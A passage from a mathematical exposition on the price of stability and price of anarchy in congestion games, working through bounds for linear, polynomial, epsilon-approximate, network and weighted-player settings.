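The cyclic game that attains the price of anarchy gives only the trivial lower bound of 1 on the price of stability, because its optimum is also an equilibrium. A better lower bound needs a game in which every equilibrium costs more than the optimum, and an upper bound needs a proof that every game has at least one equilibrium whose cost is within the bound. Researchers proved matching bounds of 1 + 1/√3 ≈ 1.577 for linear costs in 2005 and 2006, and solved the general polynomial case in 2013.

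### Why the best equilibrium is harder to bound

A proof about the price of anarchy can use the fact that no player gains by switching, because this holds in every equilibrium. The best equilibrium also has the property that no other equilibrium has a lower cost, but nobody has found a way to write that property as inequalities on the loads. Bilò (2011), in *A Unifying Tool for Bounding the Quality of Non-Cooperative Solutions…*, gives this as the reason the standard methods don't guarantee an exact value for the price of stability.

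Proofs can avoid this difficulty by bounding the cost of an equilibrium that players reach by improving switches from the optimum, as Anshelevich and colleagues did to prove the bound d + 1. The best equilibrium costs no more than this one. A proof can then use the facts that no player gains by switching and that the equilibrium's P is at most the optimum's. The price of anarchy of these selected equilibria is an upper bound on the price of stability, although in principle the bound might not be tight.

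Lower bounds on the price of stability are also difficult to prove, because every equilibrium of the game must have a high cost. The simplest way to ensure this is to design a game with only one equilibrium. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, point out that the worst price of stability for linear costs appears only in the limit of infinitely many players, whereas three players are enough for the price of anarchy.

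### Linear costs

The linear lower bound comes from Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria of linear congestion games*. The smallest interesting version of their game has five players. Player i chooses between an equilibrium set Eᵢ and an optimum set Oᵢ, made up of three kinds of resources:

- a private resource, which only Oᵢ contains and which costs 9x at load x;
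- for every ordered pair of different players i and j, a resource that belongs to Eᵢ and Oⱼ and costs x/2;
- five resources g₁ to g₅ with cost x, where gₛ belongs to Oₛ and to the equilibrium sets of the other four players.

If everyone chooses their optimum set, each player's cost is 9 + 4·(1/2) + 1 = 12. If everyone chooses their equilibrium set, each g has four users, and each player's cost is 4·(1/2) + 4·4 = 18. With these coefficients, a player's two sets always have the same cost, which is 12 + 1.5t when t of the other four players choose their equilibrium sets. If the private resources cost slightly more than 9x, the equilibrium set always has a strictly lower cost, so the game has a single equilibrium, and its cost is almost 3/2 times the optimum's.

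Christodoulou and Koutsoupias use N players and one g-resource for every group of m players. The group's members use it in the optimum, and everyone else uses it in the equilibrium. As N grows with m at about 21 percent of N, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost tends to 1 + 1/√3. In that limit, each g-resource has 2 + √3 ≈ 3.73 times as many users in the equilibrium as in the optimum.

For the upper bound, take c(x) = x and write x and y for the loads in the selected equilibrium and the optimum. The potential of a resource with load x is x(x+1)/2, so the two facts about the selected equilibrium become

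Σ x² ≤ Σ (y² + y − x) (potential),

Σ x² ≤ Σ (xy + y) (no player gains by switching).

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias averaged the two inequalities. For whole numbers x and y, the averaged right-hand side is at most x²/16 + 3y²/2 on each resource, so the price of stability is at most (3/2)/(15/16) = 1.6.

That left a gap between 1.577 and 1.6. Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing*, closed it by weighting the inequalities unequally, and the journal version by Caragiannis and colleagues (2011) contains the proof. They give the potential inequality the weight ν = 2√3 − 3 ≈ 0.464 and the other one the rest. On each resource it is then enough to show that

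(1−ν)·xy + y + ν·y² − ν·x ≤ μ·x² + λ·y², with μ = 7 − 4√3 ≈ 0.072 and λ = 2√3 − 2 ≈ 1.464.

The inequality is obvious for y = 0. For y = 1, the right side exceeds the left by μ·x(x−1), which is negative only between 0 and 1, so never for a whole number. For y of 2 or more, the difference is a square plus (√3−1)y − 3/4, which is positive. The inequality also holds for the constant part of a cost function, because its coefficient on the right, λ, equals 1 + ν. The price of stability is therefore at most λ/(1−μ) = 1 + 1/√3.

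The substitute equilibrium is good enough here, but not in every subclass. If each strategy is a single resource, the price of anarchy for linear costs can still be as high as 5/2, but Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2006 that the price of stability falls to 4/3. The potential inequality cannot prove this result, because some of these games have an equilibrium whose potential is below the optimum's but whose cost is more than 4/3 of the optimum's. Their proof instead starts from the optimum and, at each step, moves a player off the most expensive resource that anyone wants to leave. The resulting equilibrium costs at most 4/3 of the optimum's cost. A game with two players and two resources with costs x and (2+ε)x, where ε is small, shows that 4/3 is the best possible bound.

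### Partial results for quadratic and cubic costs

Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis replaced the many g-resources of the linear game with one shared resource. Some players have no choice but to use it. The others use it in the equilibrium but not in the optimum. Their paper listed the price of stability for higher degrees as an open problem.

Bilò made the first progress on it by treating the upper bound as a linear program in which the loads are fixed and the coefficients of the cost functions are the unknowns. The program maximizes the equilibrium's cost subject to the two inequalities, with the optimum's cost set to 1. Any feasible solution of the dual, which assigns a multiplier to each inequality, gives an upper bound. For quadratic costs, the multipliers 0.318 and 0.453 give a bound of 2.362, and for cubic costs a similar pair gives 3.322.

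Bilò's lower bounds were 2.1859 for x² and 2.7558 for x³. They come from the game with one shared resource, with x² or x³ in place of x and coefficients chosen so that the equilibrium choice has a lower cost whatever the others do. That requirement on the coefficients made the lower bounds too low. The upper bounds turned out to be within 0.001 of the exact values.

### The formula

George Christodoulou and Martin Gairing found the exact value for every degree in 2013 and published the journal version in 2016. The price of stability for polynomial costs of degree at most d is the maximum over r > 1 of

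[(2^d·d + 2^d − 1)·r^(d+1) − (d+1)·r^d + 1] / [(2^d + d − 1)·r^(d+1) − (d+1)·r^d + 2^d·d − d + 1].

The number r is the ratio between the equilibrium load and the optimum load on a heavily used resource. For d = 1 the expression is

(3r² − 2r + 1) / (2r² − 2r + 2).

The expression equals 1 at r = 1, rises above 3/2, then falls towards 3/2 as r grows. Its derivative is zero where r² − 4r + 1 = 0, so the maximum is at r = 2 + √3, the load ratio of the 2005 game. The maximum value is (18 + 10√3)/(12 + 6√3) = 1 + 1/√3.

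### The upper bound for every degree

The proof averages the same two inequalities. Write S(x) for c(1) + … + c(x), the potential of a single resource. Since the selected equilibrium's potential is no higher than the optimum's,

Σ x·c(x) ≤ Σ [x·c(x) + (d+1)·(S(y) − S(x))].

The potential inequality alone gives the bound d + 1 again. The equilibrium inequality, Σ x·c(x) ≤ Σ y·c(x+1), gives the price of anarchy if we use it alone. With weight ν on the potential inequality and 1 − ν on the equilibrium inequality, the task is to find constants for which every resource satisfies

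(1−ν)·y·c(x+1) + ν·[x·c(x) + (d+1)·(S(y) − S(x))] ≤ μ·x·c(x) + λ·y·c(y).

The ratio is then at most λ/(1−μ), as before. For c(x) = x^d, three kinds of load determine the constants:

- With x = 0 and y = 1, the inequality requires λ ≥ 1 + νd.
- With x = 1 and y = 1, it requires μ + λ ≥ (1−ν)·2^d + ν.
- With x = r·y and both loads very large, S(x) is close to x^(d+1)/(d+1), and the inequality becomes μ·r^(d+1) + λ ≥ (1−ν)·r^d + ν.

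Taking equality in the conditions from the small loads gives

λ = 1 + νd and μ = 2^d − 1 − ν·(2^d + d − 1).

With these constants, λ/(1−μ) falls as ν rises, so ν should be as large as the condition for large loads permits. That condition has to hold for every r. Solving it for ν gives

ν ≤ [(2^d − 1)·r^(d+1) − r^d + 1] / [(2^d + d − 1)·r^(d+1) − r^d − d + 1] for every r > 1.

Ratios r of 1 or less impose no restriction on a weight between 0 and 1. The best ν is the smallest value of the right-hand side. Substituting the right-hand side for ν in λ/(1−μ) gives the formula of Christodoulou and Gairing, which is largest at the r that makes ν smallest. The rest of the proof shows that no other pair of whole-number loads, and no lower power of x, needs larger constants.

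For quadratic costs the best weight is ν ≈ 0.584, with λ ≈ 2.167 and μ ≈ 0.082, which gives a price of stability of 2.361. Bilò's multipliers, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.584 and 0.416. These were already optimal to three decimals, and the only thing missing was a game that gave a better lower bound.

### A game with a single, expensive equilibrium

The matching game has k players who always use one shared resource and n players who choose. Player i, numbered from 1 to n, can take an equilibrium set Eᵢ or an optimum set Oᵢ. Eᵢ contains the shared resource and all the resources Bᵢⱼ for j ≠ i. Oᵢ contains a private resource Aᵢ and all the resources Bⱼᵢ for j ≠ i. Each Bᵢⱼ therefore has one potential user in the equilibrium, player i, and one in the optimum, player j. The following costs make the construction work:

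- shared resource: x^d;
- Aᵢ: (k+i)^d·x^d, plus a tiny surcharge;
- Bᵢⱼ: βⱼ·x^d if i < j, and 2^d·βᵢ·x^d if i > j,

where βⱼ = [(k+j)^d − (k+j−1)^d] / (4^d − 1).

With n = k = 1 and d = 1 there are no B-resources, and the game is the two drivers' game with one driver committed to road A. The other driver's cost is 2 on the shared road and slightly more than 2 elsewhere, which gives a ratio of almost 4/3.

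With more players, the equilibrium depends on the B-resources. When all lower-numbered players use their equilibrium sets and all higher-numbered players use their optimum sets, player i would raise the load on the shared resource to k + i by joining it. The shared resource would then cost player i exactly as much as Aᵢ does without the surcharge. The B-resources also cost player i the same either way. For each other player j, one of Bᵢⱼ and Bⱼᵢ has a coefficient 2^d times the other's. Given player j's choice, player i would either be alone on the resource with the larger coefficient or share the other with player j, and both cost the same. Only the surcharge on Aᵢ breaks the tie, in favour of Eᵢ.

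When a higher-numbered player j switches to Eⱼ, the cost of the shared resource rises for player i, which is a reason to avoid it. But player j also leaves Bᵢⱼ, which lowers the cost of Eᵢ by (2^d − 1)·βⱼ, and joins Bⱼᵢ, which raises the cost of Oᵢ by 2^d·(2^d − 1)·βⱼ. These amounts add up to (4^d − 1)·βⱼ = (k+j)^d − (k+j−1)^d. If players i+1 to j all switch, the sum of these amounts equals the rise in the cost of the shared resource. If any other group of higher-numbered players switches, the sum is at least as large as the rise, because the increments of x^d grow with x. Player i therefore prefers Eᵢ whatever the higher-numbered players do, provided that the lower-numbered players use their equilibrium sets.

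The induction starts with player 1, who has no lower-numbered players to consider and so always prefers E₁. Once player 1 chooses E₁, player 2 always prefers E₂, and so on up to player n. All n players therefore use their equilibrium sets in any equilibrium, so the equilibrium is unique.

The smallest quadratic example with B-resources has k = 1 and n = 2. If we multiply all costs by 3 and leave out the surcharges, the shared resource costs 3x², A₁ costs 12x², A₂ costs 27x², B₁₂ costs x² and B₂₁ costs 4x².

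| Player 1 | Player 2 | Cost of player 1 | Cost of player 2 | Cost of the fixed player | Social cost | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O₁ | O₂ | 16 | 28 | 3 | 47 | 47 |
| E₁ | O₂ | 16 | 31 | 12 | 59 | 47 |
| O₁ | E₂ | 28 | 28 | 12 | 68 | 47 |
| E₁ | E₂ | 28 | 31 | 27 | 86 | 47 |

Each switch leaves the switching player's cost unchanged, so P stays at 47. But every switch to an equilibrium set raises someone else's cost, and the social cost rises from 47 to 86. With the surcharges, the last row is the only equilibrium, and its cost is about 1.83 times that of the first row. The game also shows why using the potential does not weaken the upper bound. Its best equilibrium is its only one, and P there is lower than at the optimum by no more than the surcharges.

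### From the game to the formula

To approach the exact value, let n and k grow with (n+k)/k close to r. Dividing all costs by k^(d+1) gives the following totals in the limit:

| Resources | Load in equilibrium | Load in optimum | Total cost in equilibrium | Total cost in optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | n + k | k | r^(d+1) | 1 |
| All Aᵢ | 0 | 1 | 0 | (r^(d+1) − 1)/(d+1) |
| All Bᵢⱼ | 1 | 1 | b | b |

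Here b = [d·r^(d+1) − (d+1)·r^d + 1] / [(d+1)(2^d − 1)]. The formula comes from adding up the columns, dividing one total by the other and multiplying top and bottom by (d+1)(2^d − 1). The same pairs of loads determined λ, μ and ν in the upper bound, so every inequality in that proof is tight in the limit.

The table shows why the best r is intermediate. A larger r raises the shared resource's cost in the equilibrium relative to its cost in the optimum. But keeping the players there also requires higher-cost B-resources, which add the same amount to both totals and pull the ratio towards 1. For linear costs at r = 2 + √3, the equilibrium total is 13.93 + 3.73 and the optimum total is 1 + 6.46 + 3.73.

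No finite game in this family reaches the limit. With linear costs, 11 fixed players and 30 who choose, the ratio is 1.566.

### The values, and the approach to d + 1

Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives a short equation for the best load ratio:

r^(d+1) + d = (d+1)·2^d·r.

The larger solution is the relevant one. The table lists the formula's values at that solution, alongside the price of anarchy from the previous section.

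| d | Best r | Weight ν | Price of stability | d + 1 | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.73 | 0.464 | 1.577 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.38 | 0.584 | 2.361 | 3 | 9.583 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 0.693 | 3.322 | 4 | 41.54 |
| 4 | 2.98 | 0.786 | 4.398 | 5 | 267.6 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 0.860 | 5.526 | 6 | 1,514 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 0.990 | 10.941 | 11 | 88,562,706 |

In *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021) credit Christodoulou and Gairing with the exact values and note that the price of anarchy grows exponentially with the degree, while the price of stability grows only polynomially. This difference depends on all players having the same size, since *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* shows that the price of stability also grows exponentially when sizes can differ.

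The distance to d + 1 follows from the equation for r. At the best r,

(d + 1) − price of stability = d²·(r − 1) / [(2^d + d − 1)·r − d].

This distance is 0.423 for linear costs, rises to 0.678 for d = 3, and then shrinks because 2^d in the denominator grows faster than d². For large d it is roughly d²/2^(d+1).

The simple proof of the bound d + 1 shows why. Its steps lose nothing when two conditions hold. The equilibrium's cost must come from heavily loaded resources, where the social cost is nearly d + 1 times the potential, and the optimum's cost must come from resources with one user, where the two are equal. In the game above, the shared resource and the Aᵢ nearly meet these conditions, but the Bᵢⱼ violate the first because they have one user in the equilibrium too. At high degrees, a small coefficient on a B-resource is enough to deter a player from switching, because a second user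 multiplies the resource's cost by 2^d. The B-resources' share of the total cost therefore tends to 0 as d grows, and the weight ν on the potential inequality tends to 1.

### Games with dominant strategies

A dominant strategy is one that is at least as good for a player as any alternative, whatever the others do. Players with dominant strategies don't need to predict each other's behaviour, so a high-cost equilibrium in dominant strategies is an especially strong example of inefficiency. The linear game of 2005 has such an equilibrium, so the price of stability for linear costs is the same whether or not we restrict the class to games with a dominant-strategy equilibrium.

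In the general game, player 1 has a dominant strategy, but a later player may not. For example, with quadratic costs, one fixed player and three who choose, E₃ would cost player 3 about 18.93 and O₃ only about 16.93 if players 1 and 2 both used their optimum sets. Player 3 chooses E₃ only because players 1 and 2 will choose E₁ and E₂. With linear costs, the cost of the shared resource falls by the same amount each time a user leaves, and the B-resources can offset that amount exactly. With quadratic costs, it falls less at the second departure than at the first, but the B-resources offset the same amount for each, so player 3 is better off with O₃ when both leave.

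Christodoulou and Gairing proved that, for quadratic costs, a dominant-strategy equilibrium costs at most 7/3 ≈ 2.333 times the optimum. This is below the price of stability of 2.361, so no choice of coefficients lets a game with such an equilibrium reach that value.

A short argument for 7/3 uses an inequality that ordinary equilibria need not satisfy. If the equilibrium strategies are dominant, each player would also prefer theirs when all the others are at the optimum. Suppose for simplicity that no player's two strategies have a resource in common; overlaps change a few terms but not the result. Adding up over all players gives

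Σ x·c(y+1) ≤ Σ y·c(y),

alongside the usual Σ x·c(x) ≤ Σ y·c(x+1). For c(x) = x² and all whole numbers x and y,

4·[y(x+1)² − x³] + 3·[y³ − x(y+1)²] ≤ 7y³ − 3x³.

For example, when y = 1, the right side exceeds the left by x(x−2)², which is never negative. The two inequalities for the players imply that each bracket sums to at least 0 over all resources, so 3 times the equilibrium's cost is at most 7 times the optimum's. Linear and constant terms satisfy the same inequality with slack.

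The exact value for games with dominant strategies still appears to be unknown beyond linear costs. For quadratic costs it lies between 2.1859, the ratio in Bilò's game, and 7/3. For cubic costs it is at least 2.7558, again from Bilò's game, and at most 3.322, the price of stability.

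## Other equilibria, networks and weighted players, 2005 to 2025

The exact values in the last two sections are for pure equilibria of games in which each player adds one unit of load and any set of resources can be a strategy. Players may instead choose at random, learn from experience or accept a choice slightly worse than their best one. Their strategies may have to be routes through a network, and some players may add more load than others. Both values stay the same when players randomize or learn. Unequal loads raise the price of anarchy only moderately, but they make the price of stability grow exponentially with the degree.

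### Players who randomize or learn

In a mixed equilibrium, each player chooses a strategy at random, independently of the others, and no player can lower their expected cost by switching. In a correlated equilibrium, the choices may depend on one another, as if a mediator drew an arrangement from a publicly known distribution and told each player only their own part. No player gains by ignoring this advice. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that each player do at least as well, on average, as they would by committing to one fixed strategy before the draw.

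Every pure equilibrium is also mixed, every mixed equilibrium is correlated, and every correlated equilibrium is coarse correlated. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example in which four players each choose one of six resources, and each player's cost is the number of players on the chosen resource. In a pure equilibrium they all choose different resources, and each has a cost of 1. If every player chooses a resource uniformly at random, the result is a mixed equilibrium in which each player's expected cost is 1 + 3/6 = 3/2.

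In a coarse correlated equilibrium of the same game, the players use either only the three even resources or only the three odd ones. Two players share one of the three, the other two are alone, and all such arrangements are equally likely. The average cost is again 3/2. A player who committed to resource 0 would have it to themselves half the time and would otherwise share it with one other player on average, so their expected cost would also be 3/2. But this is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player whom the mediator sends to resource 2 knows that resource 3 is empty and would rather go there.

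Coarse correlated equilibria matter because they describe what happens when players learn. When players repeat a game many times, a player's regret is their average cost minus the average cost that the best single strategy would have given them against the same choices by the others. Simple learning algorithms drive regret towards zero, and if all players use one, the frequencies of the arrangements approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The players need not settle on one arrangement, and in the example they could cycle through the even and odd arrangements forever with no regret.

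### Smoothness

The proof of the upper bound on the price of anarchy uses the equilibrium condition only in its first step. After that, it relies on the resource inequality

y·c(x+1) ≤ μ·x·c(x) + λ·y·c(y),

which holds for all whole numbers x and y, whether or not x is an equilibrium load. Let s be any arrangement, s* the optimum and C the social cost. Write Cᵢ(s) for player i's cost in s, and Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for that player's cost after switching alone from s to their strategy in s*. Adding the resource inequality over all resources gives

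Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

Roughgarden calls a game smooth if this inequality holds, with fixed λ and μ, for every pair of arrangements. He introduced the idea at a conference in 2009. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, s is random, and taking expected values gives

E[C(s)] = Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·E[C(s)].

The first inequality follows from the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium, because s*ᵢ is a fixed strategy that player i could have chosen in advance. The second follows from smoothness, which applies to every arrangement in the draw. So the expected social cost is at most λ/(1−μ) times the optimum, the same bound as for pure equilibria. Since pure equilibria reach this bound, the price of anarchy is the same for all four kinds of equilibrium.

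For learners, averages over the rounds replace the expected values, and the players' regrets appear as an extra term. With linear costs, where μ = 1/3 and λ = 5/3, the result is

average social cost ≤ (5/2)·optimum + (3/2)·(sum of the players' regrets).

The bound tends to 5/2 as the regrets vanish. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had extended the 5/2 bound to mixed and correlated equilibria in 2005, and Blum and colleagues had studied the corresponding ratio for learners, which they called the "price of total anarchy". Roughgarden showed that one argument covers all these cases.

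Smoothness also limits how often the social cost can be high while players switch one at a time, before they reach an equilibrium. Reaching one can take exponentially many steps even with linear costs. Suppose that the player with the most to gain always moves next, and that an arrangement is bad if its social cost exceeds the optimum by a factor of more than λ/((1−μ)(1−δ)), for some small δ. In a bad arrangement, the players' possible savings from switching to their optimal strategies add up to at least δ(1−μ) times the social cost, which is never less than the potential P. The next move therefore lowers P by at least a fraction δ(1−μ)/N, where N is the number of players. Since P never rises, the number of bad arrangements is at most of order N/(δ(1−μ)) times the logarithm of the starting value of P divided by its minimum.

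The price of stability also stays the same, but for a different reason. A larger set of equilibria could only lower it, by including one with a lower cost. But in the games that approach the exact value, player 1's equilibrium set always gives player 1 a strictly lower cost than any other choice, whatever the other players do. Player 1 must therefore always use that set in a coarse correlated equilibrium, because otherwise committing to it in advance would lower player 1's cost. Once player 1's choice is fixed, the same argument applies to player 2, and then to each remaining player in turn, so the high-cost equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium of the game.

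### Why smoothness proofs give the exact value

A proof that used more facts about pure equilibria might give a smaller bound. This happens for unweighted games on parallel links, where every player chooses one link from the same list. With linear costs, the price of anarchy of pure equilibria on such links is 4/3. No smoothness proof can give this bound, because it would also apply to mixed equilibria, which can be worse. For example, if two players each toss a coin to choose between two links whose cost equals their load, each has an expected cost of 3/2, compared with 1 if they used separate links.

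Roughgarden proved that, for any set of cost functions that are never negative and never fall with load, the smallest λ/(1−μ) that a smoothness proof can give is exactly the price of anarchy of pure equilibria in congestion games with those cost functions. His proof generalizes the cyclic game that attains the value for polynomials. At the best λ and μ, two of the resource inequalities usually hold with equality, and each corresponds to a cost function, an equilibrium load and an optimum load. Two cycles of resources with those functions and loads, in the right proportion, give a game that reaches the bound. In the remaining cases, a single cycle reaches the bound or a sequence of games approaches it.

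The result depends on the players' costs adding up to the social cost. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) shows that the standard argument does not apply if the players' costs add up to less than the social cost in even one arrangement, and that its bound is not exact if they always add up to more. The second case arises when players pay taxes that the social cost leaves out.

### Players who tolerate a small loss

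In an ε-equilibrium, no player can lower their cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε by switching alone. This allows more arrangements, so the price of anarchy rises and the price of stability falls. The proof by smoothness needs only one change, a factor of 1 + ε on the cost of switching, and gives

(1+ε)·λ / (1 − (1+ε)·μ).

For linear costs this is 5(1+ε)/(2−ε) with the usual constants. The constants that are best for exact equilibria are not always best for larger ε, however, and these give no bound at all once ε reaches 2. Christodoulou and colleagues found the exact price of anarchy for every ε and every degree:

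(1+ε)·[v·(z+1)^d − u·z^(d+1)] / [v − (1+ε)·u],

where z is the largest whole number for which z^(d+1)/(z+1)^d is less than 1 + ε, u is (z+2)^d − (z+1)^d, and v is (z+1)^(d+1) − z^(d+1). At ε = 0, z is k, and the formula is the one for exact equilibria. As ε grows, the worst games put more players on each resource.

| ε | Price of anarchy, linear | Price of anarchy, quadratic | Price of stability, linear |
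|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 9.583 | 1.577 |
| 0.1 | 2.895 | 11.19 | 1.421 to 1.491 |
| 0.5 | 4.714 | 20.29 | 1.091 to 1.224 |
| 1 | 7.333 | 36.74 | 1 |

If players ignore savings of up to about 9 percent (ε = 0.1), the price of anarchy for linear costs rises by 16 percent. The upper bounds in the last column come from the formula (1+√3)/(ε+√3), which Christodoulou and colleagues proved for ε up to 1. Their lower bounds match it only at ε = 0 and ε = 1.

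The price of stability falls to 1 when ε equals the degree d, because the optimum is then an ε-equilibrium. Suppose one player switches strategy at the optimum. On each resource they leave, used by x players before the switch, the social cost falls by x·c(x) − (x−1)·c(x−1), which is at least the player's own cost there, c(x). On each resource they join, it rises by at most d + 1 times the player's new cost there. Since no switch can lower the social cost of the optimum, the player's old cost is at most d + 1 times the new one.

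*The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* gives an upper bound of (d+1)/(1+ε) on the price of stability of ε-equilibria with unweighted players, for ε up to d. For linear costs this bound is weaker than that of Christodoulou and colleagues, but it covers every degree d.

### How many players the worst case needs

The cyclic game that attains the price of anarchy needs only k + 2 players, which is at most five for degrees up to 6. The price of anarchy is no lower for classes of games with more players, because those classes include the same game with extra players who do not affect its costs.

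The price of anarchy is lower in games with few players, since with N players it is at most N^d. No load exceeds N, so a player who switches to their strategy in the optimum has a cost of at most c(N) on each of its resources, which is at most N^d times what that resource costs them in the optimum. This bound is exact for two players. Let each player i have a resource Aᵢ with cost 2^d·x^d and a resource Bᵢ with cost (2^d − 1)·x^d. In the optimum player i uses Aᵢ and Bᵢ, and in the equilibrium player i uses the other player's A and both Bs. The equilibrium costs 2^d times the optimum, and both players are indifferent between staying and switching.

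The bound N^d also shows that, at least for degrees up to 6, no game with fewer players than the cyclic game can reach the exact price of anarchy. For example, the price of anarchy is at most 9 with three players and quadratic costs, below the exact value of 9.583, and at most 256 with four players and costs of degree 4, below the exact value of 267.6.

### Players with the same strategies

In symmetric games, where all players choose from the same strategies, the price of anarchy for linear costs is below 5/2 but tends to it as the number of players grows. Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden proved in *Weighted Congestion Games* that for every set of cost functions, the price of anarchy of symmetric games approaches that of general games in the same way.

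Their construction also explains the formula (5N−2)/(2N+1) for linear costs and N players. It uses the two kinds of resources from the cyclic game. One kind has one user in the equilibrium and the other has two, and both have one user in the optimum. For each kind, the construction includes a resource for every possible choice of those users. Each player's equilibrium strategy then overlaps equally with everyone's optimal strategy, so a player would have the same cost after switching to any of the optimal strategies. The game can therefore offer every strategy to every player.

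A switching player already uses some of the resources in the new strategy, namely a share 1/N of those with one user and 2/N of those with two. The load on these does not rise. If resources of the first kind have the coefficient a in total and those of the second kind b, each player's cost is a + 4b, and the cost after switching is a·(2 − 1/N) + b·(3 − 2/N). The two are equal for a = N + 2 and b = N − 1, and the ratio to the optimum is

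(a + 4b)/(a + b) = (5N − 2)/(2N + 1).

For quadratic costs, with equilibrium loads of 2 and 3, the same calculation gives a lower bound of (115N − 102)/(12N + 11) on the price of anarchy of symmetric games with N > 10 players. The bound is 9.41 for N = 100 and tends to 115/12 as N grows.

### Routes in a network

Restricting strategies to routes does not lower the price of anarchy of congestion games if players can have different origins and destinations. Roughgarden notes that the double cycle, a worst-case game, fits on a ring of two-way roads if some roads are free. The exact price of stability is also an upper bound for network games, but the game in the previous section that approaches it uses sets of resources that are not routes, so it leaves open whether network games can reach the bound.

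Less is known when all players share one origin and one destination. Correa and colleagues showed that, for linear costs, the price of anarchy of such networks still tends to 5/2 as the number of players grows. For higher degrees, Hao and Michini, in *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games*, constructed symmetric networks with a price of anarchy of at least k^(d+1). They describe this as the same worst case as for players with different destinations, but k^(d+1) is only a lower bound on the exact value for those players. For quadratic costs, the bound is 8 and the exact value is 9.583. For degree 4, they are 243 and 267.6. These results leave open whether symmetric networks can reach the exact value. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* also lists k^(d+1) in a table as the unweighted price of anarchy, but it is not the exact value there either.

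The shape of the network makes a much larger difference. A series-parallel network is either a single road or two smaller series-parallel networks joined end to end or side by side. For symmetric games on these networks, Hao and Michini proved that the price of anarchy is at most the largest possible value of

[(x+1)·c(x+1) − x·c(x)] / c(x),

over all loads x of at least 1. The numerator is the rise in social cost when one more player joins a road, and the denominator is the cost to each current user. For polynomials of degree d the largest value is 2^(d+1) − 1, at x = 1. Their lower bound grows like 2^d/d, so the upper bound is close to the truth for large d.

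Extension-parallel networks, which include parallel links, are a smaller family in which each step of the construction may add only a single road, in series or in parallel. Fotakis proved that on these networks the price of anarchy falls to its value for infinitely many tiny players.

| Unweighted games | Linear | Quadratic | Growth with the degree d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategies, or networks with many origins and destinations | 2.5 | 9.583 | about (d/ln d)^(d+1) |
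| Symmetric games, many players | 2.5 | 9.583 | about (d/ln d)^(d+1) |
| Symmetric networks, many players | 2.5 | 8 to 9.583 | about (d/ln d)^(d+1) |
| Symmetric series-parallel networks | 1.421 to 2 | at most 7 | between orders 2^d/d and 2^d |
| Symmetric extension-parallel networks | 1.333 | 1.626 | about d/ln d |

The low values in the last rows are for pure equilibria. Smoothness cannot prove them because its inequality does not depend on the shape of the network, and the example of the coin tossers shows that they can fail when players randomize.

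### Players of different weights

In a weighted game, player i has a weight wᵢ and adds that much to the load of each resource they use. The social cost multiplies each player's cost by their weight, so a resource with load x still contributes x·c(x).

A player of weight w who switches to a resource raises its load from x to at most x + w. If y is the resource's load in the optimum, every player who uses it there has a weight of at most y. The summed equilibrium condition therefore becomes

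Σ x·c(x) ≤ Σ y·c(x+y),

and the proof needs constants with y·c(x+y) ≤ μ·x·c(x) + λ·y·c(y) for all real loads. For c(x) = x^d, dividing by y^(d+1) and writing t for x/y leaves

(t+1)^d ≤ μ·t^(d+1) + λ for every real t ≥ 0.

This is the condition for unweighted games with fractional loads, which gives the bound Φ_d^(d+1), as explained earlier.

A chain of links shows that the bound is exact. Each player i from 1 to n has weight Φ^i, where Φ = Φ_d, and chooses between link i and link i + 1. For i ≤ n, link i costs x^d/Φ^((d+1)i) at load x, and link n + 1 has the same cost function as link n.

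- If every player i uses link i, each is alone, and each contributes exactly 1 to the social cost.
- If player i then switches to link i + 1, its load becomes Φ^i + Φ^(i+1) = Φ^i·(1+Φ). Because (1+Φ)^d = Φ^(d+1), the player's cost is the same as before, so nobody gains. The last player would find an empty link with the same cost function as their own.
- If every player i uses link i + 1 instead, each is again alone, but all except the last contribute only 1/Φ^(d+1).

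The ratio is n/((n−1)/Φ^(d+1) + 1), which tends to Φ^(d+1) as n grows. For linear costs it is 2.25 with ten players and 2.58 with a hundred.

| Degree d | Unweighted price of anarchy | Weighted price of anarchy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.618 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.583 | 9.909 | 3% |
| 3 | 41.54 | 47.82 | 15% |
| 4 | 267.6 | 277.0 | 4% |

The increase occurs entirely because loads no longer have to be whole numbers. With weighted players, every resource in the chain except those at the ends can have exactly Φ times as much load in the equilibrium as in the optimum.

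Bhawalkar and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy of weighted games reaches Φ_d^(d+1) even on parallel links, where the unweighted value for linear costs is only 4/3. The links in their game form levels, each with many more links than the one before. In the equilibrium, each link above the last level holds many lighter players, whose combined weight is Φ times that of the one heavier player who uses the link in the optimum. All players can use all links, but costs rise so steeply from level to level that no player gains by moving.

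Weighted games may have no pure equilibrium, as the two-player network in the first section shows, and deciding whether a game has one is computationally hard. The price of anarchy of pure equilibria therefore describes only the games that have them. Smoothness arguments avoid most of this problem because the bound Φ_d^(d+1) also covers mixed equilibria, which always exist, and coarse correlated equilibria.

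### A proof by semidefinite programming

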